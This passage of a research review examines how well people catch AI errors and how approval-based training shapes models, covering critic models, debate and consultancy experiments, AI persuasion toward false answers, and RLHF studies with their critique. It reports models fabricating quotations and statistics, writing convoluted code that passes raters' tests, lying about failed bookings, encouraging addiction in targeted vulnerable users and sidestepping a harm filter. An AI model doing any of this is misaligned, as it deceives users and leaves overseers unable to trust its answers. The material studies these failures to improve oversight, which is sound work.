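The 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem. Those answers probably contained more errors to begin with, and reviewers may have believed some false alarms, so the result does not show that critiques make reviewers four times as likely to notice an error. It is still striking, because it comes from real training data and most of the tasks did not involve code, the subject on which the researchers had trained the critic.

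Critiques help much less when the critic cannot find the error either. In another experiment, contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two programs solved a difficult contest problem, and could not run the code. Their accuracy fell as the problems got harder, and AI critiques did not significantly improve it. The critic was an early model about the size of GPT-4, so a current model would probably do better on the same problems, but its critiques could also fail to help on problems that are hard for it.

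How many false alarms are worth accepting depends on their cost. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, discuss this for an AI system that reviews code at OpenAI. They want its comments to have a high value of

p × S − V − (1 − p) × F,

where p is the probability that the comment is correct, S is what a correct comment saves, V is the cost of checking it and F is the harm from a false alarm. The value is positive if p is greater than (V + F) / (S + F). Suppose that checking a comment takes 10 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 10. A comment about a bug that would cost an hour is then worth making if it is more than 29% likely to be correct. A comment about a minor problem that would cost 15 minutes has to be more than 80% likely to be correct.

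Trębacz and colleagues let the reviewer miss some bugs to limit false alarms, so that developers would not start ignoring it. They accept more false alarms in automatic checks during training, where catching as many mistakes as possible matters more. They also warn that teams could treat a clean review as a guarantee of safety, much as the developers in the interviews treated passing tests.

A critic's errors could also become systematic errors in the ratings, because thousands of raters using the same critic may all overlook the same errors and believe the same false alarms. McAleese and colleagues point out that critics may remove some human biases and introduce new ones. Using several models may not help much. In Kim and colleagues' study of scientific reviews, pairs of AI reviewers overlapped in 21% of their criticisms, compared with 3% for pairs of human reviewers. The AI reviewers also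 made more incorrect criticisms than the best human reviewer of each paper. But about a quarter of their criticisms raised something no human reviewer had mentioned, so people and models together should find more than either alone.

### Whether errors become harder to see as models improve

None of these tests measures how often people miss mistakes made by today's strongest models. People wrote the planted flaws in the summaries and the contractors' code, researchers designed the agent's defects, and the wrong assertions came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Stronger models make fewer errors, but the remaining ones may be subtler.

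Saunders and colleagues provide some evidence for this from five models of different ability. Labelers found faults in more than 85% of the summaries from the weakest models and in fewer than 70% of those from the strongest. The better summaries may have had fewer faults, or labelers may have missed more of them. The researchers therefore had models critique the summaries in which labelers had found a fault. The critiques were less likely to be helpful when the summary came from a stronger model, so the faults in stronger models' summaries seem to have been harder to point out, at least for AI critics. The critics improved faster than the faults became harder to point out, but human raters will not improve at the same pace.

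More recently, Trębacz and colleagues tested OpenAI's AI code reviewer on problems that people had already identified. It consistently found a larger share of them in code written by people than in code written by Codex, OpenAI's coding model. The reviewer and Codex share an underlying model, so they may both miss problems that a human reviewer would notice.

Researchers could measure how a model's greater ability affects raters by having the same people judge wrong answers from an older and a newer model to the same questions, mixed with correct answers. Wen and colleagues compared two versions of one model in a similar way, but they were studying the effect of training the model on human approval, not the effect of greater ability.

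Users can benefit from a stronger model even if its errors are harder to see. If a model is wrong 20% of the time and raters miss half of its errors, 10% of all its answers are errors that raters miss. If a better model is wrong 5% of the time and raters miss 90% of its errors, that share falls to 4.5%.

The outlook is worse for ratings as a training signal. Suppose raters keep the accuracy of the programmers who judged assertions, accepting 74% of correct answers and rejecting 49% of wrong ones, while the model improves:

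| Answers that are wrong | Accepted answers that are wrong | Rejected answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41% | 65% |
| 10% | 7% | 17% |
| 2% | 1.4% | 4% |

With the strongest of these models, 96% of rejections would be mistaken, even though the raters are no worse at judging answers. Training on their verdicts would then mostly teach the model to avoid whatever makes a correct answer look wrong. Raters would probably learn to reject fewer answers from a model that is nearly always right, so they would reject fewer correct answers but could also miss more errors.

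People might also become less alert after seeing the agent succeed. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came immediately after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, but in 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second group had only six people, so this is no more than a hint that a single success can have this effect.

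## Experiments on persuasive arguments for wrong answers

In most of the tests above, nobody defended the error. But a model can also argue for a wrong answer, select evidence that supports it and reply to objections. Researchers have measured how much this changes people's judgments by assigning advisers to argue for right and wrong answers.

### One adviser or two

Many of these experiments use QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts, mostly science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. A judge who hasn't read the story has little chance of knowing the answer, while an adviser who has read it can quote from it. The judge is therefore like a rater who knows less than the model. In "consultancy", one adviser argues for an assigned answer, which is wrong half the time, and the judge isn't told whether it is right. In "debate", two advisers argue for opposite answers.

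The earliest results were discouraging. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, gave crowdworkers 90 seconds with a story. Adding excerpts chosen by writers made the workers more accurate, but adding the writers' arguments for each answer did not. In a follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), they added rebuttals and again found no benefit. Later experiments kept the story from the judges and let them see only the passages that advisers quoted, which the system marked as genuine. The table shows how often judges chose the right answer:

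| | No arguments | One adviser | Two opposing advisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, with rebuttals | 75% | – | 72% |
| Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, human advisers | – | 74% | 84% |
| The same study, GPT-4 as adviser | – | 80% | 78% |
| Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, GPT-4-Turbo as adviser | 60% | 78% | 88% |

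The first row is not comparable with the others because its judges could look at the story for up to five minutes and could decline to answer. They also never had only one adviser, so the study can't show whether adding an opponent undoes the harm that one adviser does.

A lone adviser was better than nothing in the experiment by Khan and colleagues, where accuracy rose from 60% to 78%. But the average hides a large difference between honest and dishonest advisers. Let a be the share of right answers that judges accept from a consultant, and b the share of wrong answers they accept, which is the false positive rate. When half of the assigned answers are wrong,

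the consultant's success rate = (a + b) / 2, and
the judge's accuracy = (a + 1 − b) / 2.

In the study by Michael and colleagues, human consultants deceived judges in 40% of the cases where they argued for the wrong answer. If consultants argued for right and wrong answers equally often, the judges' overall accuracy of 74% implies that they accepted the right answer in about 88% of the cases where consultants argued for it. The judges could therefore tell right answers from wrong ones to a considerable degree.

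The formulas also show why persuasiveness can lower accuracy. A more persuasive consultant raises a, b or both, and accuracy falls whenever b rises more than a. If the consultant always succeeds, accuracy is 50%, the same as random guessing.

Khan and colleagues tested this by making their advisers more persuasive in steps. They used best-of-N sampling, generating up to 32 versions of each argument and having a second model pick the one most likely to persuade a judge. The second model had not read the story, so it selected for approval rather than truth. More persuasive consultants made the GPT-4-Turbo judge less accurate, because persuasiveness increased more for those arguing for wrong answers. The researchers suggest that the models' earlier training had already made them good at defending correct answers, which left more room to improve their arguments for wrong ones. In debates, the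 same procedure made the judge more accurate.

The evidence that this pattern holds for human judges is thinner. People were less accurate when judging debates between weaker models than with GPT-4-Turbo, as expected, but those models were also weaker in ways other than persuasiveness. When Michael and colleagues replaced GPT-4 with skilled human advisers, judges' accuracy rose from 78% to 84% in debate and fell from 80% to 74% in consultancy. Each change could be due to chance, though both fit the pattern. GPT-4 was also unconvincing at the time when it argued for wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time in those cases, compared with only 74% when it argued for the right answer.

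The judges' mistakes help explain why an opponent is useful. In 52% of the wrongly judged human consultancies in that study, and 74% of those in the study by Khan and colleagues, the judge had failed to get the decisive evidence from a dishonest consultant. An opponent would have had a strong reason to quote it. Wrong verdicts in debates more often involved an honest debater who had overlooked good evidence, which should happen less as debaters improve.

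A model judge became less accurate when Khan and colleagues removed the genuine quotations and left only the arguments, and more accurate when they left only the quotations. They warn that without verified evidence, which raters usually lack, a dishonest debater could invent a different story.

Debate has also had some success outside fiction. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), human judges' accuracy on questions about ten scientific and technological discoveries rose from 41% to 58% after a debate. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that judges assessed claims about COVID-19 more accurately after debate than after consultancy. Consultancy raised confidence more than debate did among judges with mainstream views who began and ended with the wrong verdict.

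The advantage may be smaller when people already trust the model. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) told evaluators that a model was usually but not always right. None of the simple methods they tested improved accuracy overall, although in one of the two studies, showing arguments for both answers helped when the model was wrong.

### Truthful and deceptive advisers

Conversations about factual questions can test more directly whether truth makes an argument more convincing. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave people 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability and similar subjects, many of them counterintuitive. Participants answered about half correctly, then discussed five of the questions with an adviser assigned to defend one of the two answers.

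In one experiment, participants got no feedback on whether their answers were right. On the first four questions, GPT-4.5 argued for the correct answer with some participants and for the wrong answer with others. On a fifth question, which participants were unsure about, it argued against their initial answer. It persuaded 90% of those it had advised correctly and 89% of those it had misled on all four earlier questions.

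People resisted more when they knew the answer. In another experiment, the last question repeated the one each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, which averaged 95%. GPT-4.5 persuaded 38% of them to abandon their correct answer after a record of good advice and 48% after a record of bad advice, a difference that could be due to chance. A one-line message naming the wrong answer persuaded only 16% to 19%, so the arguments themselves had an effect. When participants learned the correct answer after each question, the adviser with a bad record succeeded only 21% of the time, compared with 67% for the one with a good record.

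Combining their experiments, Jones and colleagues found that models persuaded people who initially disagreed 81% of the time when arguing for the truth and 71% when arguing for a falsehood. Their analysis suggests that the advantage of arguing for the truth was about 17 points among people who were 90% confident in their first answer and one point among those who were 50% confident. The advantage arose mainly because people who were confident in a correct answer were harder to persuade, so a rater with no view on the subject has little such protection.

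Models seem to be better than most people at defending falsehoods. In the last of these experiments, participants talked either to GPT-5 or to another participant. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, made a similar comparison in a quiz that paid for correct answers, and paid the human persuaders for success. The table shows how often people chose the answer that the adviser defended:

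| Adviser | Defending the right answer | Defending the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (Jones and colleagues) | 78% | 63% |
| Human participants (Jones and colleagues) | 65% | 33% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Liu and colleagues) | 89% | 46% |
| Paid human persuaders (Liu and colleagues) | 85% | 35% |

The upper two rows include only people who had first chosen the other answer. The lower two include everyone, even people who would have answered correctly without advice, which makes truthful advice look more effective than it was and deceptive advice less effective. The overall rate is a fairer measure of persuasion in the quiz. The researchers chose at random which answer each persuader defended, so the answers of quiz takers who ignored the advice would have matched it half the time. Quiz takers followed Claude 68% of the time and human persuaders 60%, so Claude changed about 18 answers in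 100 and human persuaders about 10.

Other experiments have found that false explanations can persuade people as much as true ones, or more. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), 1,192 people rated news headlines before and after GPT-3 explained why they were true or false, and the deceptive explanations were more convincing than the honest ones. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports that when GPT-4o argued for conspiracy theories, it raised belief in them about as much, on average, as it lowered belief when it argued against them. Large changes in belief were still more common when the model argued against a theory, with 16% of people moving by 40 points or more, compared with 7% when it argued for one.

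### Political persuasion and accuracy

The largest study of what makes models persuasive concerns politics. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 UK adults talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. They used a 100-point scale to measure how far participants moved towards the model's assigned position, compared with people who had no such conversation. They also used an AI system with web search to check 466,769 claims the models made. The system's accuracy scores correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

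Telling a model to use facts and evidence worked best of the eight strategies tested. It moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point. The researchers also trained a reward model to predict changes in opinion. At each turn, they used it to select, from at least 12 candidate replies, the one predicted to change opinion most. This raised the effect of a small Llama model from about 6 points to 9, matching a version of GPT-4o.

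Most of the changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate:

| Change | Effect on opinion, points | Share of claims rated accurate, points |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model chooses the replies (Llama models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 version | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Training on persuasive conversations (Llama models) | +0.3 (not significant) | +4.9 |
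| Instruction to use invented facts instead of facts (large Llama model) | −0.7 (not significant) | −2.5 |

The instruction to use facts also reduced accuracy. Under that instruction, 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the others. With the most persuasive combination of methods, the model made 22 checkable claims per conversation, compared with an average of 6, and 30% were inaccurate, compared with 16%. That is roughly 6.6 inaccurate claims per conversation instead of 0.9.

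Inaccuracy itself does not seem to have made the models more persuasive. Models persuaded people more when they made more claims, and inaccurate claims gave no extra benefit once Hackenburg and colleagues controlled for the number of claims. Telling models to invent facts did not help either, but this was a weak test because the instruction lowered accuracy only slightly. A model asked for many facts may plausibly run out of accurate ones, while people reward the quantity without checking the facts. This would still be a problem for ratings, because raters would reward the less accurate conversation even if the model gained nothing from lying.

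Later studies broadly confirm that models are persuasive, but their results vary. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that models now outperform even elite competitive debaters. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that the effect of asking for facts varied between models, so the link between facts and persuasion may not be general. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), a field experiment, found only a weak effect outside surveys. Hackenburg and colleagues had already doubted that people would sit through long political conversations unless paid. Annotators are paid to read long answers, so the survey results may be a better guide to their behavior than to voters'.

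### Persuading someone and winning a comparison

None of these experiments measured which answer people would prefer in the kind of comparison used for training. A persuasive answer may change a user's mind and still lose to one that is shorter, kinder or more useful. People may also rate an answer highly when it leaves their beliefs unchanged. Conclusions on political issues usually have no gold label, so Hackenburg and colleagues could check only the claims supporting them.

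People's ratings can reflect an adviser's errors even when their choices do not. In Jones and colleagues' experiment without feedback, the adviser that was always wrong was as persuasive as the one that was always right, yet participants judged that it made incorrect statements more often (4.0 versus 3.0 on a seven-point scale). They also rated it slightly less reliable, though that difference was not statistically clear. People rating a bad adviser after several conversations might therefore mark it down a little, even if each of its arguments had persuaded them.

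Consultancy is closer to rating than political persuasion is, because the judge has to decide whether an answer is correct. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that anyone deciding whether to accept a single model's answer is in the position of a consultancy judge. A preference comparison shows the rater two answers, but it differs from debate because neither answer responds to the other, and both may contain the same mistake. Its nearest equivalent is the first experiment by Parrish and colleagues, in which reading two independent arguments did not improve judges' accuracy.

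The advisers were also told which side to argue, whereas an ordinary model is usually meant to give the right answer. For this reason, Michael and colleagues describe consultancy as a worst-case version of RLHF. If judges accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as in their human consultancies, 31% of accepted answers would be wrong when half of all answers are wrong, but only 5% when one in ten is. This assumes that judges would check a mostly reliable model just as carefully. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) compares debate with a form of consultancy that does not force the adviser to defend a false answer. This form resembles training more closely, but the judges in the study are AI systems.

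The experiments show that models can produce convincing support for false answers and that people often accept it, especially on subjects they do not know. They also show that a developer can increase this ability without intending to deceive anyone, since the selection procedure used by Khan and colleagues had no information about which answer was true. They cannot show how often a model would use the ability unprompted. To study that, researchers have to train a model on approval without assigning it a side, as Wen and colleagues did, and their model learned to fabricate evidence.

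## Training experiments that reward human approval

A bias in human ratings changes a language model only if the model learns it during training. To test this, researchers train a model on ratings, or on a reward that imitates them, and compare its answers before and after. A reward model or a simulated user usually replaces the human rater during training. Wen and colleagues then had real people judge the resulting answers, which makes their experiment the most informative of its kind, though it is also the most disputed. Three shorter results, on length, agreement and manipulation, provide context.

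### Training on a preference for length

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained models with 7 billion parameters on three sets of preferences. In WebGPT, people compared long answers to general questions. Stack treats the answer with more upvotes on a technical forum as the better one. In RLCD, a model wrote a better and a worse reply to each prompt under different instructions.

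Answers became longer in all three cases, and their reward scores rose. To find out how much of the gain came from length, the researchers grouped answers into bands 20 tokens wide and compared scores before and after training within each band. Answers in the same band are nearly the same length, so the average gain within bands shows how much the answers improved in other ways, according to the reward model.

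| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before training, tokens | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after training, tokens | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Total gain in reward | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Gain among answers of similar length | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Share of the gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

The 2% for WebGPT is a rough figure, because few answers had the same length before and after training. With a stronger penalty to keep the model closer to its starting point, the share rose to 15%, which is still low.

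They then dropped the reward model and rewarded length alone. An answer earned 1 − |length / L − 1|, where L was a target of between 120 and 250 tokens, so an answer half as long as the target earned 0.5 whatever it contained. Simulated raters, which were themselves language models, compared the results with answers from the untrained model:

| Share of comparisons won against the untrained model | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
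|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training with a reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Training on length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Longest of eight untrained answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

In the last row, for WebGPT, the longest of eight answers from the model without this training averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of the time, while answers from the model trained on length averaged only 118 tokens and won 56%. Training on length therefore changed something besides length, which suggests that the raters were not simply rewarding padding. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty for straying from the starting point ruled out mere repetition, so the model had to find more to say. If so, some of the extra length was useful content, as it may have been in the lawyers' comparisons.

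The results show a more serious flaw in the reward models than in the raters. When the researchers balanced the WebGPT data so that longer and shorter answers won equally often, the reward model's accuracy at predicting preferences fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. It had learned little from these comparisons except that longer answers tended to win. Longer answers won only slightly more often in the original data, so training can turn a slight preference into a large change in behavior.

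### Training on a preference for agreement

Sharma and colleagues looked for a similar effect on sycophancy, using the reward model used in training Claude 2. They measured three forms. Feedback sycophancy is praising a text more when the user claims to like it. Answer sycophancy is a change in accuracy when the user suggests an answer. Mimicry sycophancy is repeating a user's mistake, for example by analyzing a John Donne poem as Sylvia Plath's because the user attributed it to her.

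In one experiment, the researchers used best-of-N sampling, in which a reward model chose the best of up to 32 answers to each prompt from an earlier Claude model. Choosing from more answers reduced answer and mimicry sycophancy. In another, they tracked Claude 2 through reinforcement learning with the same reward model, and both feedback and mimicry sycophancy increased. The starting model, the prompts and the training method all differed, so it isn't clear why mimicry sycophancy fell in the first experiment and rose in the second.

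A further comparison gives better evidence that the reward model contributed to the sycophancy. The researchers began each conversation with a short exchange in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant agreed. The same reward model, scoring the same candidate answers, then consistently gave its top score to less sycophantic ones. Less sycophantic answers were therefore available, and without the added exchange the reward model had scored some of them below more sycophantic answers.

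Claude 2 was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so human preferences cannot be the only cause. Sharma and colleagues point out that a reward model that strongly penalized sycophancy should have trained it out, but it remained. The study therefore supports the claim that training on approval failed to remove sycophancy and increased some forms of it, which is weaker than the conclusion people often draw. The reward model was trained on human judgments of helpfulness and an AI system's judgments of harmlessness.

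### Training on simulated users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports much more extreme behavior in a model trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The researchers started with a small Llama 3 model that already had safety training, and used other language models to play the users.

In one scenario, a user asked the chatbot to book a trip, and the booking system returned an error that the user could not see. Simulated users tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot admitted the error. After training, the chatbot told users that the booking had succeeded, or tried to talk them out of the trip. In another scenario, users wanted support for harmful behavior such as drug use or violence, and gave good ratings when the chatbot encouraged it. The chatbot learned to encourage the behavior within a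 few rounds of training.

Most real people would not reward a chatbot for encouraging an addiction, so Williams and colleagues repeated the second scenario with only 2% of users rewarding such replies. The prompt included background on each user, which suggested that this 2% were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage their addictions while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not distinguish this model from the original, since they rarely contain the cues that trigger the harmful replies.

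Having another model filter harmful conversations out of the training data often helped. In the booking scenario, however, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and instead learned to discourage users from traveling, which the filter was less likely to catch. Mixing in ordinary safety data did little to reduce the harmful behavior, even when it made up three-quarters of the training data.

The researchers also let a trained model reason in writing before it replied. The model almost always justified harmful replies as good for the user and rarely stated a harmful motive. Written reasoning does not always reflect how a model reaches its answer, so this is weak evidence about whether the model was pursuing ratings for their own sake.

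The users were simulated, and the researchers had built in their exploitable preferences. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn through training to find a small group of users who reward bad answers, but not how large that group is in reality. Williams and colleagues expect paid annotators to be harder to exploit in this way because a model usually knows nothing about the annotator who will judge it, so it can exploit only weaknesses that many annotators share. Users, by contrast, reveal a good deal about themselves in the conversations they rate.

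### Training a model and then asking people to check it

Wen and colleagues tested whether training exploits these shared weaknesses, using common RLHF methods and never instructing the model to deceive anyone.

The first task used questions about long texts from QuALITY, the collection used in the debate experiments. A model had to choose between two answers, one of them correct, and argue for its choice. In the second task, a model had to write Python programs to solve difficult exercises from the APPS collection. Both models were small, with 7 billion parameters. The QuALITY model had first learned to imitate arguments from the debate study by Michael and colleagues, so it already wrote somewhat like an advocate.

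The researchers used three rewards in separate training runs:

| Task | Source of the reward |
|---|---|
| QuALITY, general reward | A reward model trained on users' votes from Chatbot Arena |
| QuALITY, task-specific reward | A reward model trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments, from the study by Khan and colleagues |
| APPS | A rule that accepts any program that passes the two easiest tests |

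The researchers did not have enough human verdicts on programs to train a reward model for APPS, so they used a rule that imitates the students' own checks.

For QuALITY, 35 people hired through the freelance platform Upwork judged the answers. Most were teachers, writers, editors or college students. They had three minutes per question and could consult the full text. For APPS, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. The researchers had first hired 45 people for QuALITY and 20 for APPS, then dropped those who did badly in training, cheated or were very careless. The remaining raters were therefore probably better than average.

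Raters judged answers to 250 questions in each setting without knowing whether an answer came from the trained or the untrained model, and no rater saw the same question twice. They rated their confidence that each answer was correct at 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, and ratings above 50% counted as approval.

| Reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
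| QuALITY, general | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| QuALITY, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| APPS | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The trained models were correct barely more often than the untrained ones, so nearly all of the extra approval was undeserved. With the task-specific reward, raters were wrong 58.5% of the time on questions with only two possible answers, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. However, some of these errors may reflect caution, because being unsure about a correct answer counted as rejecting it.

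The false positive rates cover only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, about 100 in each setting. If each answer had a single verdict, the margin of error on each increase would be about 13 points. The exact sizes of the increases are therefore uncertain, but probably none is due to chance.

Error rates rose for 71% of the raters with the task-specific reward, 76% with the general reward and nine of the ten students, so a few gullible raters do not explain the result either. People tried at least as hard with the trained model's answers. The raters for QuALITY used their full three minutes on answers from before and after the training, and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds versus 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The QuALITY raters also became more certain of their mistakes, giving more wrong answers a confidence of 100%. The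 students more often chose 75%, perhaps because they knew that the problems were hard.

### How the wrong answers became convincing

Both versions of the QuALITY model invented evidence. The untrained model's quotations were sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, and it might start by defending one answer and end by defending the other. The trained model argued for one answer throughout and supported it with evidence that looked relevant.

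One question was about redirecting funds in connection with open-access journals, which are free to read. Both models chose the wrong answer, that publishers would end up with more money. The untrained model gave a vague argument about publishers saving on subscriptions. The trained model gave what looked like two quotations from the text, with named researchers, dates and sums in the billions of dollars. Wen and colleagues describe these statistics as fabricated. Even if genuine, the figures would not have supported the answer, because they concerned the benefit to national economies, not publishers' income. The rater still agreed with the answer and wrote that the statistics indicated it was correct.

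Mistakes in programs became harder to find in a different way. In one problem, people are queuing for tickets that cost 25 rubles, each with a note worth 25, 50 or 100. The clerk starts with no money, and the program has to determine whether everyone can get change. A rater saw that a line in the untrained model's program referred to the previous two people in the queue and would probably fail near the beginning of the queue. The trained model's program was also wrong but had no such line, and the rater accepted it after it passed all five tests the rater had written.

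The trained model's incorrect programs also had fewer separate functions and more complicated nested conditions, which made them harder to follow. Raters who could not follow the logic had to rely on their own tests, which the programs were likely to pass. In one case, only the trained model's program passed every test the rater wrote, even though it passed just 26.8% of the full set of tests and the untrained model's program passed 58.3%.

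The reward and the students both relied on easy tests, so training would naturally produce programs that handle simple cases and fail on difficult ones. This explanation is simpler than supposing that the model had worked out how to deceive the students. Developers should still worry about this, because it can happen without the model knowing anything about its raters, as long as the raters' checks have the same gaps as the tests used for the reward.

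Wen and colleagues tried to detect the errors with a method that predicts from a model's internal activity whether it is misbehaving, but it did little better than guessing on the programs from this experiment. The same method had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code in response to a trigger. It may have failed here because the model had no internal record of its programs being wrong.

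### Rewarding correct answers instead

If the flawed reward caused these effects, a reward for being right should reduce them. Wen and colleagues tested this by rewarding the QuALITY model only for choosing the right answer and the programming model only for passing all the tests. Raters then judged the results on 160 of the original 250 questions.

Correctness rose, so the training method was capable of improving the models. The false positive rate rose much less than before. Approval rose only slightly or fell, although more of the answers were right. On QuALITY, the reward depended only on the choice of answer, so training did not reward good explanations, and the model's unconvincing ones often left raters unsure. A developer who went by approval alone might therefore have preferred the more convincing model to the more accurate one.

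In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) rewarded OpenAI models only for the correct final answer to school math problems. The models became accurate but wrote solutions that people found difficult to check in a limited time. Rewarding only correctness removes the incentive to persuade without giving the model a reason to be understandable.

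Their remedy combined the two goals. They trained a small model, the verifier, to judge whether a solution was correct, and a larger model to write solutions in two roles. In the "helpful" role, the larger model earned reward for correct solutions that convinced the verifier. In the "sneaky" role, it earned reward for wrong solutions that convinced the verifier. As training went on, people became better at judging the helpful solutions and worse at judging the sneaky ones, although the reward came from a small model, not from people.

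A model trained to be convincing can help or harm a rater, depending on whether the answer it defends is correct. Kirchner and colleagues designed the reward so that, in the helpful role, any correct solution scored higher than any incorrect one, and convincingness affected the ranking only among solutions that were equally correct. The method needs gold labels, which are easy to get for school math but often unavailable for the questions on which developers most depend on human judgment. The helpful model also solved fewer problems than the one trained for correctness alone.

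### The critique

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) reran Wen and colleagues' QuALITY training with the general reward, using the original code. They got a similar result, with the reward rising while accuracy fell slightly. But the trained models gave the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others.

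When Chandna and colleagues searched the code for a cause, they found two problems. The first was that the code cut each text, which averaged about 5,000 tokens, to its first few hundred before giving it to the model. They had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened versions, and it judged that between 86% and 88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. GPT-4o can misjudge this, but it chose the right answer more than 90% of the time when it had the full text, so the estimate is probably roughly right.

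The second problem was that the reward model did not receive the text. Its input was the question, the two possible answers and the model's argument, so it could assess whether an argument sounded good but could not check whether a quotation was real.

Together, these problems change the meaning of the result. A model that usually cannot determine the right answer cannot earn more reward by being right more often, only by defending its guesses better. Chandna and colleagues argue that this comes close to deliberately inducing misleading behavior, which Wen and colleagues had criticized in earlier studies and set out to avoid.

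The critics then corrected the setup. They gave the full text to both the model and the reward model, which required replacing Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, a newer model that can read much longer inputs. They also had the model reason before giving its answer instead of afterwards, and rewrote the reward model's instructions, which now described a system for marking genuine quotations. After these changes, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, while in the original experiment it had slipped from about 52% to 50%. (The critics' training curves show a rise from 36% to 70%, but training improved accuracy greatly on either measure.)

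The critics had changed several things at once, so they also tested the new model and instructions with the original restrictions on the text. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the text accounts for most of the improvement. However, the critics define exploiting the reward as accuracy falling while the reward rises, and this no longer happened. They conclude that the original result is fragile, because it disappeared with a newer model and more realistic instructions even when the text was still restricted.

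That conclusion depends on a strict definition. Wen and colleagues claimed only that training makes models more convincing without making them more accurate, not that it makes them less accurate. A model whose reward rises while its accuracy stays near chance would fit that description quite well. The critics did not ask anyone to judge the model's wrong answers, so whether people would have found them more convincing is unknown.

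### The reply, and what nobody has retested

According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers replied that the flaws in the reward were deliberate, because real human evaluators also work with limited information. The first author also pointed out that the judges in the earlier study by Khan and colleagues had not read the whole story either. The critics answer that those judges at least had verified quotations and, in the debates, an opposing adviser, whereas this reward model had only the argument.

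The critics also object that the paper never mentions these restrictions. This is slightly unfair, since an appendix table lists the reward model's inputs and the story is not among them. But the paper does not discuss the omission or mention that the model itself was given only a fragment of the text, and most readers would have assumed otherwise.

The reply seems reasonable for the reward model but weak for the language model. Real raters often judge summaries of reports they have not read, or advice on subjects they do not know, and a reward model trained on their ratings will lack the same knowledge. But a developer who wants a language model to answer questions about a document will normally give it the document. A model that has the information it needs can at least attempt a correct answer, and correct answers are often easier to defend.

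The critics had a small computing budget, as each run with full texts took eight high-end processors about three days, and they left three parts of the original study untested:

- They did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows how often people would accept wrong answers from the corrected model.
- They did not retrain with the task-specific reward, though they see no reason why it would escape the same problems, since that reward model never saw the text either.
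- They did not retrain the programming model.

The programming result is probably the least affected. The code cut short 30% to 35% of the problem descriptions, leaving the rest complete, and limited programs to 384 tokens. The critics suggest that this limit may have encouraged dense programs that were hard to read, but they consider the problem less extreme than the one with QuALITY. Another plausible cause of the effect, unrelated to missing text, is that the reward and the students relied on similarly simple tests.

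### What survives

The human study's findings hold despite the critique. Experienced readers who had the full text accepted many more wrong answers from the trained model than from the untrained one, and students who could run the code made the same kind of mistake. Training had made the models' errors more convincing to people, with rewards that human judgments had shaped only indirectly. The dispute is about how often ordinary training would have the same effect.

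For QuALITY, the experiment shows what happens when a model cannot find the right answer and the reward does not distinguish it from wrong ones. This finding is much narrower than the paper's title suggests. The increase of about 24 points in the false positive rate is not a reliable estimate of what RLHF does to a typical chatbot. Chandna and colleagues themselves consider the underlying risk plausible, especially for future models. They also accept that training on users' feedback has led to misleading behavior in commercial products, but they consider annotators' feedback different in important ways.

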